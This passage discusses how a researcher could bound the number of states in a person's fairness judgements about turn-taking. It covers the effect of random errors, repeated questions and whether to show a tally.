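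Even four labels produce more than a million traces of ten steps, too many for anyone to judge, but a researcher can get a lower limit on the number of states from far fewer questions. Suppose A has chosen the music $i$ times in a row and B has then chosen $j$ times, where $i$ and $j$ each run from 1 to 10. The resident says whether the turns are now fair in each of the 100 cases. If her ten rows of answers, one for each value of $i$, are all different, any machine that fits them has at least ten states. If she treats every run of six or more by A alike, there are only six different rows. The researcher can then repeat the test with runs of up to 20 to see whether the number of different rows keeps rising.

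The papers discussed here on inferring reward machines contain no such curve for people, because their teachers and demonstrators are programs. The film and cold-water experiments come fairly close to providing one for one kind of judgement, since duration neglect is roughly what a plateau would look like.

Random mistakes would be a serious problem in a test with people because they make identical rows look different. If 10% of yes-or-no answers are wrong, two rows of ten answers that should be identical will match only about 14% of the time. Someone with no memory of turns could appear to need nearly ten states. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises the match rate to about 84%, but that takes 500 questions, and people may simply repeat what they said before.

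Erratic growth is harder to interpret, but repeating questions helps identify its cause. If the resident gives different answers to the same question within minutes, she is probably making mistakes. If her answers agree within each session but differ between sessions months apart, her values may have changed. If her answers depend on how the researcher describes the case, a label is probably missing. For example, she might think ten turns in a row for A are fine if B was away, but the sequence of As and Bs doesn't record B's absence.

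The researcher must also decide whether to show her a tally. Without one, a plateau may mean only that she lost count. A tally would let her easily distinguish 19 turns from 20, but it may also lead her to think she should treat them differently. It would be sensible to test some people with a tally and some without, then give the whiteboard test to those who lost count.
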